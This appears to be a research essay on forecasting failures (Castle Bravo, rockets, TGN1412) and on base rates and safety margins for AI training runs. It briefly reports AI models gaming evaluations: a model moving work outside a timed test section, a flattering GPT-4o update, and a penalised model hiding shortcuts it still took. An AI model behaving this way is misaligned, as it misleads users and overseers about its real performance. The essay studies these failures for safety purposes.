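Even a measured result can be ambiguous. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to make a piece of code run faster. Opus 4.6 sped the code up 190 times with the standard software around the model and 427 times with an experimental version. The best result from Mythos Preview, a newer model, was 399 times, which is more than double the older model's standard result but below its experimental one. A forecast would have to state in advance which software results to compare, or the forecaster could later choose the more flattering comparison.

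Some surprising results also shrink when people check them. In a test that asked Mythos Preview to speed up the training of a language model, it moved work outside the timed section, and Anthropic excluded the resulting score. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution was real but smaller or different than people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. A count based on first impressions would have included too many results that exceeded expectations.

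Calculating how often training runs surprise their developers would require a list of every run above some size, with developers entering each run before it begins. The developer would record the planned training and forecast the loss and the results on a fixed set of tasks and dangerous abilities, giving a range with a stated probability for each forecast. Forecasts of behaviour would also need numbers, such as the expected rate of attempts to get around restrictions. The developer would later add the results, any departures from the plan, and the reason if the run stopped early.

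Companies may not want competitors to see such forecasts. Before a run, a developer could instead publish a hash of its forecast, a short code calculated from the document. When the developer later released the forecast, anyone could recalculate the hash and check that nobody had changed the text. Carlini and colleagues use this method for software flaws that they can't yet describe publicly. A company could still publish hashes for several different forecasts and reveal only the most accurate one, so an outside body would have to register one forecast for each run and make sure that none went missing.

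Getting a precise answer from such a register would take years. If four of 20 independent runs were bad misses, the observed rate would be 20%, but a 95% confidence interval would extend from about 6% to 44%.

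## How careful predictions fail

A single well-documented miss can show why a careful prediction failed. Most of the misses in the earlier sections can be explained by seven causes, and many had more than one.

### Contributions that the forecast leaves out

An omitted process is one that contributes to the result but that the prediction leaves out or sets to zero. The Castle Bravo forecasters treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, and forecasts of a model's abilities from its pretraining loss leave out what post-training will add. Omitting a process is often reasonable, because nobody can model everything and its contribution may have been tiny in every earlier test. But the contribution can grow faster than the rest of the result.

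Suppose the known part of a result is proportional to the scale s, and a hidden part is proportional to its square. At the largest scale anyone has tested (s = 1), the hidden part is 1% as large as the known part:

result = s + 0.01s²

| Scale | Known part | Hidden part | Result divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
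| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11 |

The forecast fits every small test almost perfectly but is wrong by a factor of 2 after a hundredfold scale-up. Running more small tests would barely help. If each measurement has a random error of 5%, detecting a 1% excess at two standard errors takes about 100 tests at the largest scale already tested. For a 10,000-fold scale-up, a hidden excess of 0.01% is enough to double the result, and detecting it would take about a million tests. Even then, a small calibration error in the instrument could hide it.

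The danger depends on how much faster the hidden part grows. If it gains only half a power on the rest, the two become equal after a 10,000-fold scale-up instead of a hundredfold one. This helps to explain why forecasts of pretraining loss do comparatively well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the loss with two shrinking terms instead of one:

L(C) = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

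The term that shrinks more slowly eventually dominates, but it can't gain on the other very fast. In the earlier example, the known term shrank as C^(−0.155). A hidden term that hardly shrank at all would gain a factor of 1.43 on it with every tenfold increase in computation, so a contribution of 1% would grow to only about 4% after a 10,000-fold increase. This limit doesn't apply to task performance, or to the loss if something starts to make it worse as models grow.

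A prediction is suspect when forecasters call a known process negligible without saying how large it could be. Los Alamos had already planned a test fuelled mostly with lithium-7, so its designers knew the isotope could matter. Forecasters can catch this error by recalculating the full-scale result with each neglected process set to the largest value the evidence allows.

### Conditions that nobody has checked

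A forecast that includes every relevant process can still be wrong, because a formula can fail outside the range in which people have checked it. The antibody TGN1412 was safe in monkeys at doses far above the one that injured human volunteers. Koon, a hydrogen bomb with a new design, produced a small fraction of its forecast yield.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change slope. With one break, it is

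y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error and x is whatever the developer scales up, such as computation or data. Once the floor a is subtracted, the curve first falls with slope c₀ on a logarithmic plot. At x = d the slope changes by c₁, and a smaller f makes the change sharper. The constant b sets the curve's height.

With a = 0, c₁ = 2 and f = 0.1, the last factor is 0.9998 at half the scale of the break, so the error is only 0.02% below the old trend. At twice the scale of the break, the error is 75% below it. A developer who stopped at half the scale would have almost no chance of predicting the change.

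Caballero and colleagues found this limit in a real task when they trained small models to add four-digit numbers. The slope of the curve changed at about 415 training examples. Although each point was the average of more than 1,000 runs, they could extrapolate the curve accurately only if the fit included points from training sets of at least 720 examples. With noise-free simulated data, they still needed points from sets of at least 415 examples, about where the break occurs. They concluded that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

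Their formula is still useful when the data already include a break. It gave the best extrapolations of five formulas on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. However, the data in their plots typically included the region around a break, and a developer planning a much larger run may not have such data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) adds that most methods produce a single curve, even though such extrapolations are inherently uncertain.

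Developers can gauge this risk by the ratio of the planned scale to the largest scale anyone has checked. They can test their prediction method on past models over the same ratio, or train a model of intermediate size first. Neither check helps if the new conditions differ in kind from the old ones, as humans do from monkeys.

### Settings that stayed the same

A fitted law can also mislead when researchers hold something constant that should change with scale. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), whose rule led developers to make models too large, used the same learning-rate warm-up for models of every size. This harmed the small models' performance, and the fitted law wrongly included that harm in the effect of size.

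For example, suppose the part of the loss that scaling can remove is 1.00 for a small run and 0.50 for one with 100 times the computation. Extending this trend to a run with 10,000 times more computation than the second gives a forecast of 0.125. If poor settings had inflated the small run's figure by 10%, the correct forecast would be 0.151, and the original would be 17% too low.

Lourie and colleagues cite work showing that scaling laws are sensitive to the formula, the training set-up, the data collection and the fitting method. They advise each team to plot its own results and check the fit with standard statistical diagnostics. A plot of the errors can reveal that someone has fitted a straight line to a curve, but it may not reveal that the line has the wrong slope. The slope can be wrong when researchers choose a setting at one size and use it at all the others. Teams can look for such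 settings beforehand, and retuning them at several sizes is a better check than plotting the errors.

### Measures that come apart from the outcome

Developers often measure something convenient instead of what they care about. The flattering GPT-4o update won users' approval. In Google's small run with a misapplied penalty, the model mentioned fewer shortcuts while apparently taking more.

People usually trust a convenient measure because it agreed with the outcome in the past. Training can break that agreement, especially when it rewards the measure itself. One early sign is that people who examine the behaviour directly reach conclusions that conflict with the measurements, as happened with the GPT-4o update. A developer can check by measuring the real outcome in a sample of cases, and by doing so again after any training that could have changed how well the measure tracks it.

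### Objects that differ from their specification

A prediction usually describes the object its designers intended to build, which may differ from the one that is tested. The production W68 warhead yielded less than experienced designers had predicted from its specifications, and the capsules at the National Ignition Facility collapsed less evenly than the simulated ones. Software can also differ from what its designers intended. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of the Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

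Different results from supposedly identical objects are a warning. The remedy is to inspect what was actually built and base the forecast on that. For a training run, this includes checking which parts of a model's output can affect each reward or penalty. Google's mistake was of this kind.

### Margins that later changes use up

Some weapons fell short because later changes used up the margin that had helped the first version succeed. Suppose a first version delivers 30% more energy than it needs, and each later change cuts the energy delivered by 8%. After three changes it still delivers 1% more than it needs, but after four it is 7% short. Each change looks harmless, and people may keep citing the original test as evidence that the design works. A growing list of changes since the last full test is a warning sign. Designers can prevent the failure by recording how much margin remains after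 each change and testing again before it runs out.

### Assumptions that all the experts share

If the seven engineers in the MIT embankment study all misread the same soil data in the same way, averaging their forecasts could not have removed the mistake. If half the variance of each expert's error comes from a common source, averaging any number of experts reduces the typical error by at most 29%. Developers can check for this problem by asking what each estimate is based on. If the estimates are all based on the same few experiments, developers need a forecast from people with different data or a different method.

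### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The designers of the first atomic bomb had to predict whether it could ignite the atmosphere, a question with much higher stakes than Bravo's yield. In 1942, at Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, later told Horgan that the idea was "absolute nonsense" (*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*). According to Nautilus, he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

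Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report, LA-602. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the report to 1946, the year after the first nuclear test, Trinity. The decision to hold that test therefore rested on earlier estimates, which were made without any measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

The report compares how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy. Electrons in extremely hot air give off X-rays as they pass nuclei, and the X-rays escape because the air is transparent to them. The "safety factor" is the energy lost divided by the energy produced, so a reaction can sustain itself only if the factor is below 1.

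The physicists' policy was "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes their assumptions. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy to overcome their repulsion, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, although many of the possible reactions release less.

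With these assumptions, the safety factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures and fell to its minimum of 1.6 only above 100 billion degrees. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would also have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius to such temperatures, and the LessWrong post estimates that the Trinity bomb was too weak by a factor of about 100 million.

The three physicists wrote that "some other less simple mode of burning" remained a distant possibility, and that more work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and good experimental data were lacking. In their abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they wrote that dangerous temperatures would require bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration". Designers were soon planning such bombs. According to Wiescher and Langanke, larger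 weapons and underwater tests reduced the estimated safety margin, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the fusion rates. Nitrogen nuclei turned out to fuse less readily than the report had assumed.

### Bounds and best estimates

The ignition report is a bounding calculation. It uses unfavourable values for every uncertain assumption, so correcting one would normally increase the calculated safety margin. The 6 Mt forecast for Bravo was a best estimate, which uses the most likely value for each quantity, so its errors can go either way.

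Calling an assumption "conservative" can hide this difference. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts a 1939 disagreement about nuclear chain reactions. Enrico Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume they would happen and take precautions. Ord has seen the same confusion between AI developers, who conservatively assume that progress won't be faster than expected, and safety researchers, who conservatively assume that it will.

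Ord also argues that Bravo should reduce confidence in the ignition calculation. American weapon scientists had spent longer on the Bravo forecast and knew more about fusion by then, yet still made a serious error. He thinks the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, and doubts that it was.

Comparing Bravo with the calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere is unfair in one respect, because Bravo's failed prediction was a best estimate and the ignition calculation was a bound. Bravo's yield reached its predicted upper limit but did not exceed it. The ignition calculation also had much more room for error. If an overlooked reaction had raised the energy from burning air by a factor of 2.5, as in Bravo, the lowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.64, but no bomb could have heated enough air to the temperature where this mattered.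 A reader commenting on a blog post makes a similar point, citing a safety margin of about ten million. But Ord's main concern in *The Precipice* (2020) is that the model itself could be wrong.

Other weapons tests support Ord better than Bravo does. Coulomb-B, a 1957 safety test, released 15 times its stated maximum energy, so designers' upper limits could fail badly too. Even a limit that allows for wrong values in the processes it includes can fail if it leaves a process out. Wiescher and Langanke name one reaction that the ignition report omitted, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. That reaction releases too little energy to ignite the air, but the physicists had not shown that their list of reactions was complete.

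A commenter on the forum post *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition* concludes that the Manhattan Project physicists got the right answer "by accident". That goes too far, because the physicists deliberately assumed too much fusion, and later measurements confirmed that the assumption was too high. Those measurements are also better evidence than the fact that the atmosphere never caught fire, because nobody would have survived to record the opposite result.

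Ord and colleagues show how to allow for a mistake in the argument itself. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

Suppose experts estimate the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but their argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of a flaw. Long arguments are especially likely to contain a flaw. One safety analysis for a particle collider had about 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Adding a second, independent argument reduces the risk much more than refining the original number.

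### Which causes apply to AI

The table lists a main cause for each case. Some of these choices are matters of judgement, particularly where a new design or species also introduced a process that the prediction had left out.

| Case | Main cause | Also involved |
|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo's yield | Omitted process | Untested regime |
| Castle Bravo's fallout | Untested regime | Omitted process |
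| Koon | Untested regime | Omitted process |
| W68 warhead | Object differs from specification | Omitted process |
| Weapons that fell short after later changes | Margin used up | Untested regime |
| National Ignition Facility, to 2012 | Object differs from specification | Omitted process |
| TGN1412 | Untested regime | Omitted process |
| MIT embankment | Shared assumption | – |
| 2020 rule for model size | Setting nobody varied | Untested regime |
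| Coding-agent forecast for simple set-ups | Omitted process | – |
| GPT-4o update | Measure differs from outcome | – |
| Google's misapplied penalty | Object differs from specification | Measure differs from outcome |

Omitted processes, untested regimes, unvaried settings, misleading measures and shared assumptions all apply directly to large training runs. Differences from the specification apply more weakly, because a developer can copy a finished model exactly, whereas each warhead came out of the factory slightly different. The risk is mostly confined to the training run, where one mistake affects every copy. Margins used up by later changes are also a minor problem for a forecast made before training, but they matter more after release, when a developer may give a model harder tasks and more access than it had in the tests.

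Some causes have no close equivalent in weapons or rockets. People can draw more ability out of a model long after its training ends by giving it tools, better instructions or more time to reason, whereas a bomb's yield can't change after the test. A better set-up nearly doubled one Claude model's score on SWE-bench Verified without further training, so a forecast that was correct for the simple set-up would have been far too low for the better one.

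Training can also distort a model's test results. The model may have seen the problems before, or learned to leave out the written reasoning that would have revealed a shortcut. Blast instruments can give wrong readings too, but a bomb isn't trained, so its tests don't have this source of error.

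## Estimating a base rate from this record

Three of the five original forecasts for the Castle hydrogen bomb tests of 1954 missed by more than a factor of 2. That is a miss rate of 60%, but five tests are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. One way to express the uncertainty is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and update it on the results. After k misses in n tests, the updated distribution is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). Its mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the miss rate after adding one imaginary miss and one imaginary success to the record. The FAA accepts this method for rockets with at least two flights, and describes the prior as one hypothetical failure in two hypothetical flights.

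The result for Castle is Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 57% and a 90% interval from about 27% to 85%. Union's yield was 1.97 times the middle of its forecast range, so a slightly lower threshold would make it a fourth miss. The distribution would then be Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 71% and an interval from 42% to 94%.

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats the tests as independent even though the same few designers made most of the Castle forecasts with the same understanding of the fuel.

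### Castle as a biased sample

People study Castle because Bravo went wrong. If 25% of all yield forecasts missed by more than a factor of 2, a series of five independent tests would have three or more such misses about 10% of the time, and someone who searched ten such series would have about a 2 in 3 chance of finding at least one that bad. Leaving out Bravo doesn't remove this selection bias, because Romeo, which also missed, was in the same series and used a similar fuel.

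A better remedy is to add test series that nobody chose for their surprises. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Redwing* (1997) gives numerical forecasts for six shots in the 1956 Pacific series, and none missed by a factor of 2. It also describes a seventh shot, Yuma, as far below predictions, without giving a figure, and four others as close to their forecasts or within the predicted range. For Hardtack I, the 1958 Pacific series, the site has a table of forecasts for 28 shots, not counting a safety test. Seven missed, including Yellowwood, which can be counted after all because the table gives its forecast as 2.5 Mt.

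The table below adds one series at a time, using the middle of each forecast range.

| Tests included | Misses | Mean estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 3 of 5 | 57% | 27–85% |
| Castle and Redwing | 3 of 11 | 31% | 12–53% |
| The same, with Plumbbob | 8 of 32 | 26% | 15–39% |
| The same, with Hardtack I | 15 of 60 | 26% | 17–35% |
| All except Castle | 12 of 55 | 23% | 14–32% |

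Castle hardly affects the estimate when all four series are included. Counting Yuma as a miss and the four close shots as successes changes the total to 16 of 65, still about 25%. Measuring errors from the nearest end of each range would cut the misses from 15 to 12.

The threshold matters more. With a threshold of 1.5, 20 of the 60 forecasts missed (33%), and with a threshold of 3, nine did (15%). All nine of those bombs yielded less than forecast. Only five of the 60 yielded more than twice their forecast, and the largest overshoot was Romeo, at 2.75 times its forecast. For a developer worried about a model that is too capable, the 25% figure therefore includes many errors in the harmless direction.

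The range test produces a much higher miss rate. Of the 28 forecasts that gave a lower and an upper bound, 19 missed. If failing either test counts as a bad miss, the total is 30 of 60.

Novelty seems to explain many of the misses in Hardtack I. The archive's notes describe two shots as exploratory, a third as an entirely new concept, and a fourth as a test of a concept's feasibility. All four missed their forecasts by more than a factor of 2, compared with three of the other 24 shots. Two of the four, Juniper and Olive, count as misses only when compared with the middle of a wide forecast range. There are also counterexamples, such as Zuni, a Redwing shot that yielded only 1.4 times its forecast even though it was the first test of a three-stage hydrogen bomb.

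### Combining fields that differ

Including rockets means deciding how to weight the sources. Predictions missed in 15 of the 60 bomb cases, 18 of the 40 first flights in Slingshot's sample failed, and Cross and Vesely counted 15 failures in 151 early flights. Pooling them gives 48 of 251, or 19%, but that mostly reflects Cross and Vesely's sample, which makes up 60% of the cases. Weighting the three sources equally gives 27%. Neither figure is obviously right, and some launches appear in both rocket samples.

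Choosing a reference class is difficult even within one field. The FAA suggests five ways to judge whether earlier rockets are comparable to a new one: their design, how the developer built and tested them, the team's experience, the operator's record with similar vehicles, and the country. It acknowledges that there are too few new rockets to sort by all five. In practice it uses the developer's experience, but definitions of an experienced developer vary. The FAA requires at least one rocket with a demonstrated failure probability of a third or less, while Cross and Vesely require five successful launches.

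Statisticians often handle this with a hierarchical model, which treats each group as having its own rate but assumes that the rates are related. *Using phase II data for the analysis of phase III studies* (2016), a paper on medical trials, describes complete pooling, which assumes that all groups share one rate, and the opposite extreme, which estimates each group from its own data alone. A hierarchical model falls between these extremes. It pulls each group's estimate towards the average, most strongly when the group is small, which protects against reading too much into an extreme result.

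For counts, *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018), which applies the method to crime rates in towns, gives the estimate as

rate = (α + k)/(α + β + n)

Here k is the number of misses among the group's n tests. The average rate across groups is α/(α + β), and it gets as much weight as α + β tests. Suppose the average for bomb series is 25% and gets the weight of 12 tests, so α is 3 and β is 9. Castle's estimate is then 6/17, or 35%, and Redwing's is 3/18, or 17%. Hardtack I stays at 25%.

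The figure of 12 is an assumption. Castle's estimate would be 50% if the average were given the weight of only two tests, and about 27% if it were given the weight of 100. Researchers with data on many towns can estimate this weight from how much the towns differ, but four bomb series are too few to estimate it well.

For a new series with no results yet, the same assumptions give an estimate of 25%, with a 90% interval from 8% to 47%. That interval is much wider than the 17–35% in the table, which describes the average of the tests already counted. Cross and Vesely similarly note that their 90% bounds on the failure rate of rockets, from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7, apply to the average and leave out differences between developers' programmes. A forecast for AI should be even less certain, because language models differ from bombs more than one bomb series differs from another.

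*A hierarchical model for estimating the early reliability of complex systems* (Johnson, Moosman and Cotter, 2005) presents a model of this kind for new systems with few or no recorded failures. It uses data from comparable systems and includes a quality index that separates experienced manufacturers from inexperienced ones. A version for AI could use a similar index for how much a training run differs from earlier ones.

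### Very small stated risks

Sixty tests are too few to check a claim that the risk of disaster is one in a million. Such a claim depends on the argument behind it, so Ord and colleagues add a term, P(X|not A)·P(not A), for the probability that the argument is flawed (not A) and disaster (X) occurs.

Suppose a safety analysis puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, and a 10% chance of disaster if it is. The possible flaw adds 0.1 × 0.001, or 100 in a million, so it accounts for nearly all of the total risk of about 101 in a million.

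Some risk estimates are far lower than that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. Almost any chance of a mistake in the argument behind that figure would be larger than the figure itself.

Ord and colleagues take their evidence on flawed work mainly from retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Honest errors, rather than misconduct, accounted for 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. But physics may be less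 prone to error than medicine, and many errors don't matter. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, but these were largely in rounding and transcription.

The main objection is that nobody knows P(X|not A), and Ord and colleagues agree that there is very little basis for choosing a value. In the example, lowering it from 10% to 0.1% cuts the total from 101 in a million to 2 in a million. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. The safety case for an earlier American collider, the RHIC, relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but overlooked that nobody would be alive to notice if it hadn't. The collider ran for five years before two researchers pointed out the error, and their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

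Ord and colleagues give a good reply by working backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the chance of a flaw in its safety report were one in 10,000, then P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the report is flawed, would have to be below 0.15%. We can ask anyone who wants to rely on the report to defend a value that low. Doubting the method doesn't justify keeping a tiny estimate either. If there is only a 10% chance that the method is right to raise a risk from one in a billion to one in a million, the average is still about one in 10 million.

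The formula is therefore more useful for spotting an overconfident estimate than for producing a new one. It also makes little difference to ordinary forecasts. If a developer already gives a dangerous result a 10% chance, a small probability that the argument contains an error barely changes the total.

### Whether the rates apply to AI

One argument against applying these rates to AI is that most training runs are modest. Developers often repeat a familiar recipe with some changes, which is closer to the routine Hardtack shots than to the exploratory ones. Miller and colleagues at Livermore attributed their success with first tests partly to similarly conservative designs.

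Developers can also make many small training runs before a large one, and these predict the large run's loss better than small nuclear tests predict full yields. Miller and colleagues thought that predicting full yields from very small explosions was "highly uncertain if not impossible", because most of the physics is nonlinear. OpenAI, however, predicted GPT-4's loss accurately from much smaller models.

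Perhaps the biggest difference between a bomb test and a large training run is how long they take. A bomb's yield is determined in far less than a second, while a training run can take months. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run, and they can test these and stop if they find a problem. Testing may reveal a forecasting error before it does harm, though it doesn't make the original forecast more accurate.

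On the other hand, the methods that matter most may be new, as reinforcement learning was for OpenAI's first reasoning models. Even a good forecast of the loss does not show what the finished model can do. Tests on checkpoints can also miss abilities a model already has, such as those that appear only when it has better tools.

A more general objection is that AI lacks the data for evidence-based probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and that people who manage risks often have to use imprecise numbers drawn from expert judgement. The paper is right that people have to make decisions with poor data, but AI developers have even less to work from than NASA did. NASA could have used the long record of solid-fuel rocket flights, and AI developers have published nothing similar.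 Regulators do ask for numbers even when data are thin. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft guide to its licensing rules, says that a launch's safety analysis must account for the chance that the vehicle fails.

The case for applying this record's base rate to AI is weakest for predictions of a routine training run's loss and strongest for predictions of the abilities and behaviour of a model trained in a new way. A single rate for all AI training runs would hide this difference.

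### Starting rates for training runs

A run is routine here if it repeats a recipe that the developer has already used at large scale, with no more than about ten times the computation. The tenfold limit is a convention. A run is novel if it involves a new training method, a major change in data or a bigger jump in computation.

| Forecast | What counts as a miss | Routine run | Novel run |
|---|---|---|---|
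| Pretraining loss | Result outside a 90% range | 15% (guessed) | 40% (inferred) |
| Task score | Share of right or wrong answers off by more than a factor of 2 | 10% (measured in a backtest) | 30% (inferred) |
| Behaviour | Serious problem that tests missed before first use | 10% (guessed) | 30% (guessed) |

The 15% miss rate for routine loss forecasts is above the ideal 10% because fitted ranges may be somewhat too narrow. GPT-4 provides little evidence, because OpenAI published no range, and one success under a uniform prior leaves a 90% interval of 3% to 78% for the miss rate. The 40% miss rate for novel runs comes from studies of human judgement, in which 20–45% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%.

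For routine task scores, the 10% is based on eight benchmark forecasts that Bhagia and colleagues made for their larger model. None was off by a factor of 2 in the share of right answers or the share of wrong answers, and with a uniform prior, zero misses in eight gives a mean miss rate of 10%. All eight forecasts concern one model, so they are much weaker evidence than forecasts for eight separate runs would be. The 30% for novel runs is close to the rates for bombs (25%) and for early launches by experienced rocket developers (28%). It could be too low, because three of the five benchmark forecasts with a central figure missed by more than a factor of 2, although people had picked those questions because they were interesting.

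The rates for behaviour have the least support. Tests clearly missed problems in OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and Anthropic's early versions of Mythos Preview, but nobody outside the companies knows how many similar releases went smoothly. The GPT-4o case was an ordinary product update, so the rate for routine runs shouldn't be close to zero. For novel runs, any rate from 10% to 60% would be defensible.

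Each rate applies to a single forecast, except the behaviour rate, which applies to the whole run. A developer who makes ten independent task forecasts, each with a 10% chance of missing, has a 65% chance of at least one miss. Forecasts for the same run share many assumptions, so misses will tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one will be lower.

A developer can update the guesses with its own results. Suppose it treats the 30% for novel task scores as worth ten forecasts, so α is 3 and β is 7. If it registers one forecast for each of its next five novel runs and none miss, the estimate falls to 3/15, or 20%. If three miss, it rises to 40%.

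## Setting safety margins on capability forecasts

A safety margin is how far below a dangerous level a forecast should be. To choose one, a developer has to estimate how large its forecasting misses get as well as how often they happen. A developer who expects 30% of its forecasts to miss by more than a factor of 2, for example, still has to estimate how large those misses could be.

### From an error distribution to a margin

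Suppose that 68% of results fall within a factor of 2 of the forecast, and that the rest split evenly above and below. If the logarithm of the ratio of result to forecast is normally distributed, its standard deviation is one doubling. About 5% of results then lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the forecast, and 1% lie more than 2.326 above it. The 95% margin is 2^1.645, or 3.1 times the forecast, and the 99% margin is 2^2.326, or 5.0 times. A developer that accepts a 5% chance of exceeding a dangerous level should go ahead without new safeguards only if its forecast is below about a third of that level.

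Shlyakhter's finding that an exponential distribution describes large past errors better than a normal one is a reason to want more room. In a double exponential distribution, the chance that a result exceeds the forecast by more than x doublings is

P = ½ · exp(−x/b)

For 68% of results to stay within one doubling of the forecast, b must be about 0.87. Setting P to 5% then gives a margin of 2.0 doublings, or a factor of 4.0, and setting it to 1% gives 3.4 doublings, or a factor of 10.6.

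| Result exceeds forecast by more than | Chance, normal | Chance, double exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16% | 16% |
| 4 times | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 8 times | 0.13% | 1.6% |
| 16 times | 0.003% | 0.5% |

The two distributions have the same typical error, so a developer couldn't tell them apart by checking only how often results fell within a factor of 2 of the forecast. With a safety margin of a factor of 16, the risks differ about 160-fold. Under the double exponential, each further doubling of the margin still leaves about a third of the remaining risk.

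The 60 bomb forecasts from the 1950s are a rough test of the two distributions, normal and double exponential. A quarter of the forecasts missed by more than a factor of 2. A normal distribution fitted to that figure implies that 7% should miss by more than a factor of 3, and a double exponential implies 11%. The actual share was 15%. But all the bombs in that 15% yielded less than forecast, so an upper margin based on the whole record would have been wider than necessary.

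Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have mostly been too low. A developer should therefore estimate its upper margin from errors in that direction, after correcting for any consistent bias. If results have typically been 1.5 times the forecast, the 95% margin under the normal distribution rises from 3.1 to 4.7 times the forecast.

No developer will soon have enough forecasts to check margins this wide. Even if no result exceeds the 95% margin, a developer needs 59 independent forecasts to be 95% confident that the true rate of exceeding it is below 5%. For the 99% margin, a developer needs 299 to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%. Because the far tail is an assumption, a developer who publishes a margin should publish the assumed distribution with it.

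### A factor on a score is not a factor on danger

Multiplying a benchmark score by one of these margins can give a result above 100%. For example, a margin of 3.1 turns a score of 40% into 124%. Multiplying the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, avoids this problem, although odds don't measure harm any more than scores do. A score of 40% corresponds to odds of 0.67, and 3.1 times that is about 2.1, or a score of 68%.

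Suppose an attack on a computer network takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 70% of the time, independently, succeeds in 2.8% of its attacks. At 90% per step, it succeeds in 35%. The score per step rises by a factor of 1.3, while the share of attacks that succeed rises by a factor of 12. Claude Mythos Preview showed a similar contrast between its benchmark score and its number of working Firefox exploits. Harm can also rise more slowly than a score, for example if an attacker still lacks materials that no model can supply.

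Forecasts are better when they predict something close to the harm, such as the share of complete attacks that succeed or the cost of each success. Raboin (2013), in *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, gives weapons engineers similar advice. For a part that might break under a load, he prefers to calculate the margin in stress rather than load, because stress directly breaks the material.

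### Margins for untested weapons

Raboin's subject is the quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which American laboratories use to assess nuclear weapons without testing them. Its main result is a ratio:

confidence factor = (μₙ − μₜ) / √(σₙ² + σₜ²)

Here μₙ is the expected performance, μₜ is the threshold below which the weapon fails, and σₙ and σₜ are their standard deviations. If the expected performance is 8, the threshold is 3 and both standard deviations are 1, the ratio is 5/1.41, or 3.5. Raboin treats a ratio above 3 as high confidence. If the ratio is below 2, he recommends studying the margin and uncertainty in more detail, because new findings could bring it below 1.

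For a dangerous AI ability, the safe side is below the threshold, so the signs reverse. Suppose a forecast is three doublings below the dangerous level, and the developer is uncertain by one doubling about the forecast and by one doubling about where the danger begins. The ratio of the margin to the combined uncertainty is 3/1.41, or 2.1, which gives a 1.7% chance that the model is dangerous if both errors are normally distributed. A developer who treated the dangerous level as exactly known would calculate a ratio of 3 and a chance of 0.13%, which is about 13 times too low. To reach a ratio of 3 with both uncertainties included, the forecast must be about one-nineteenth of the dangerous level.

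The formula assumes that the two uncertainties are independent and that a single variable captures the failure. Raboin uses normal curves for convenience. He also calculates the ratio for the worst conditions a weapon might meet, however unlikely. The closest equivalent for a language model is to test it with the best available tools and instructions and its safeguards off.

Raboin's list of uncertainties ends with "Unknown-Unknowns". Assessors add a cautious allowance for these, but the formula doesn't determine how large it should be. A high ratio also isn't a measured failure rate. The laboratories never had enough tests to measure the reliability of a weapon's nuclear package at a stated level of confidence, and for practical purposes they report it as 1. They also apply QMU to weapons whose designs have a test history, which the developer of a new kind of model doesn't have.

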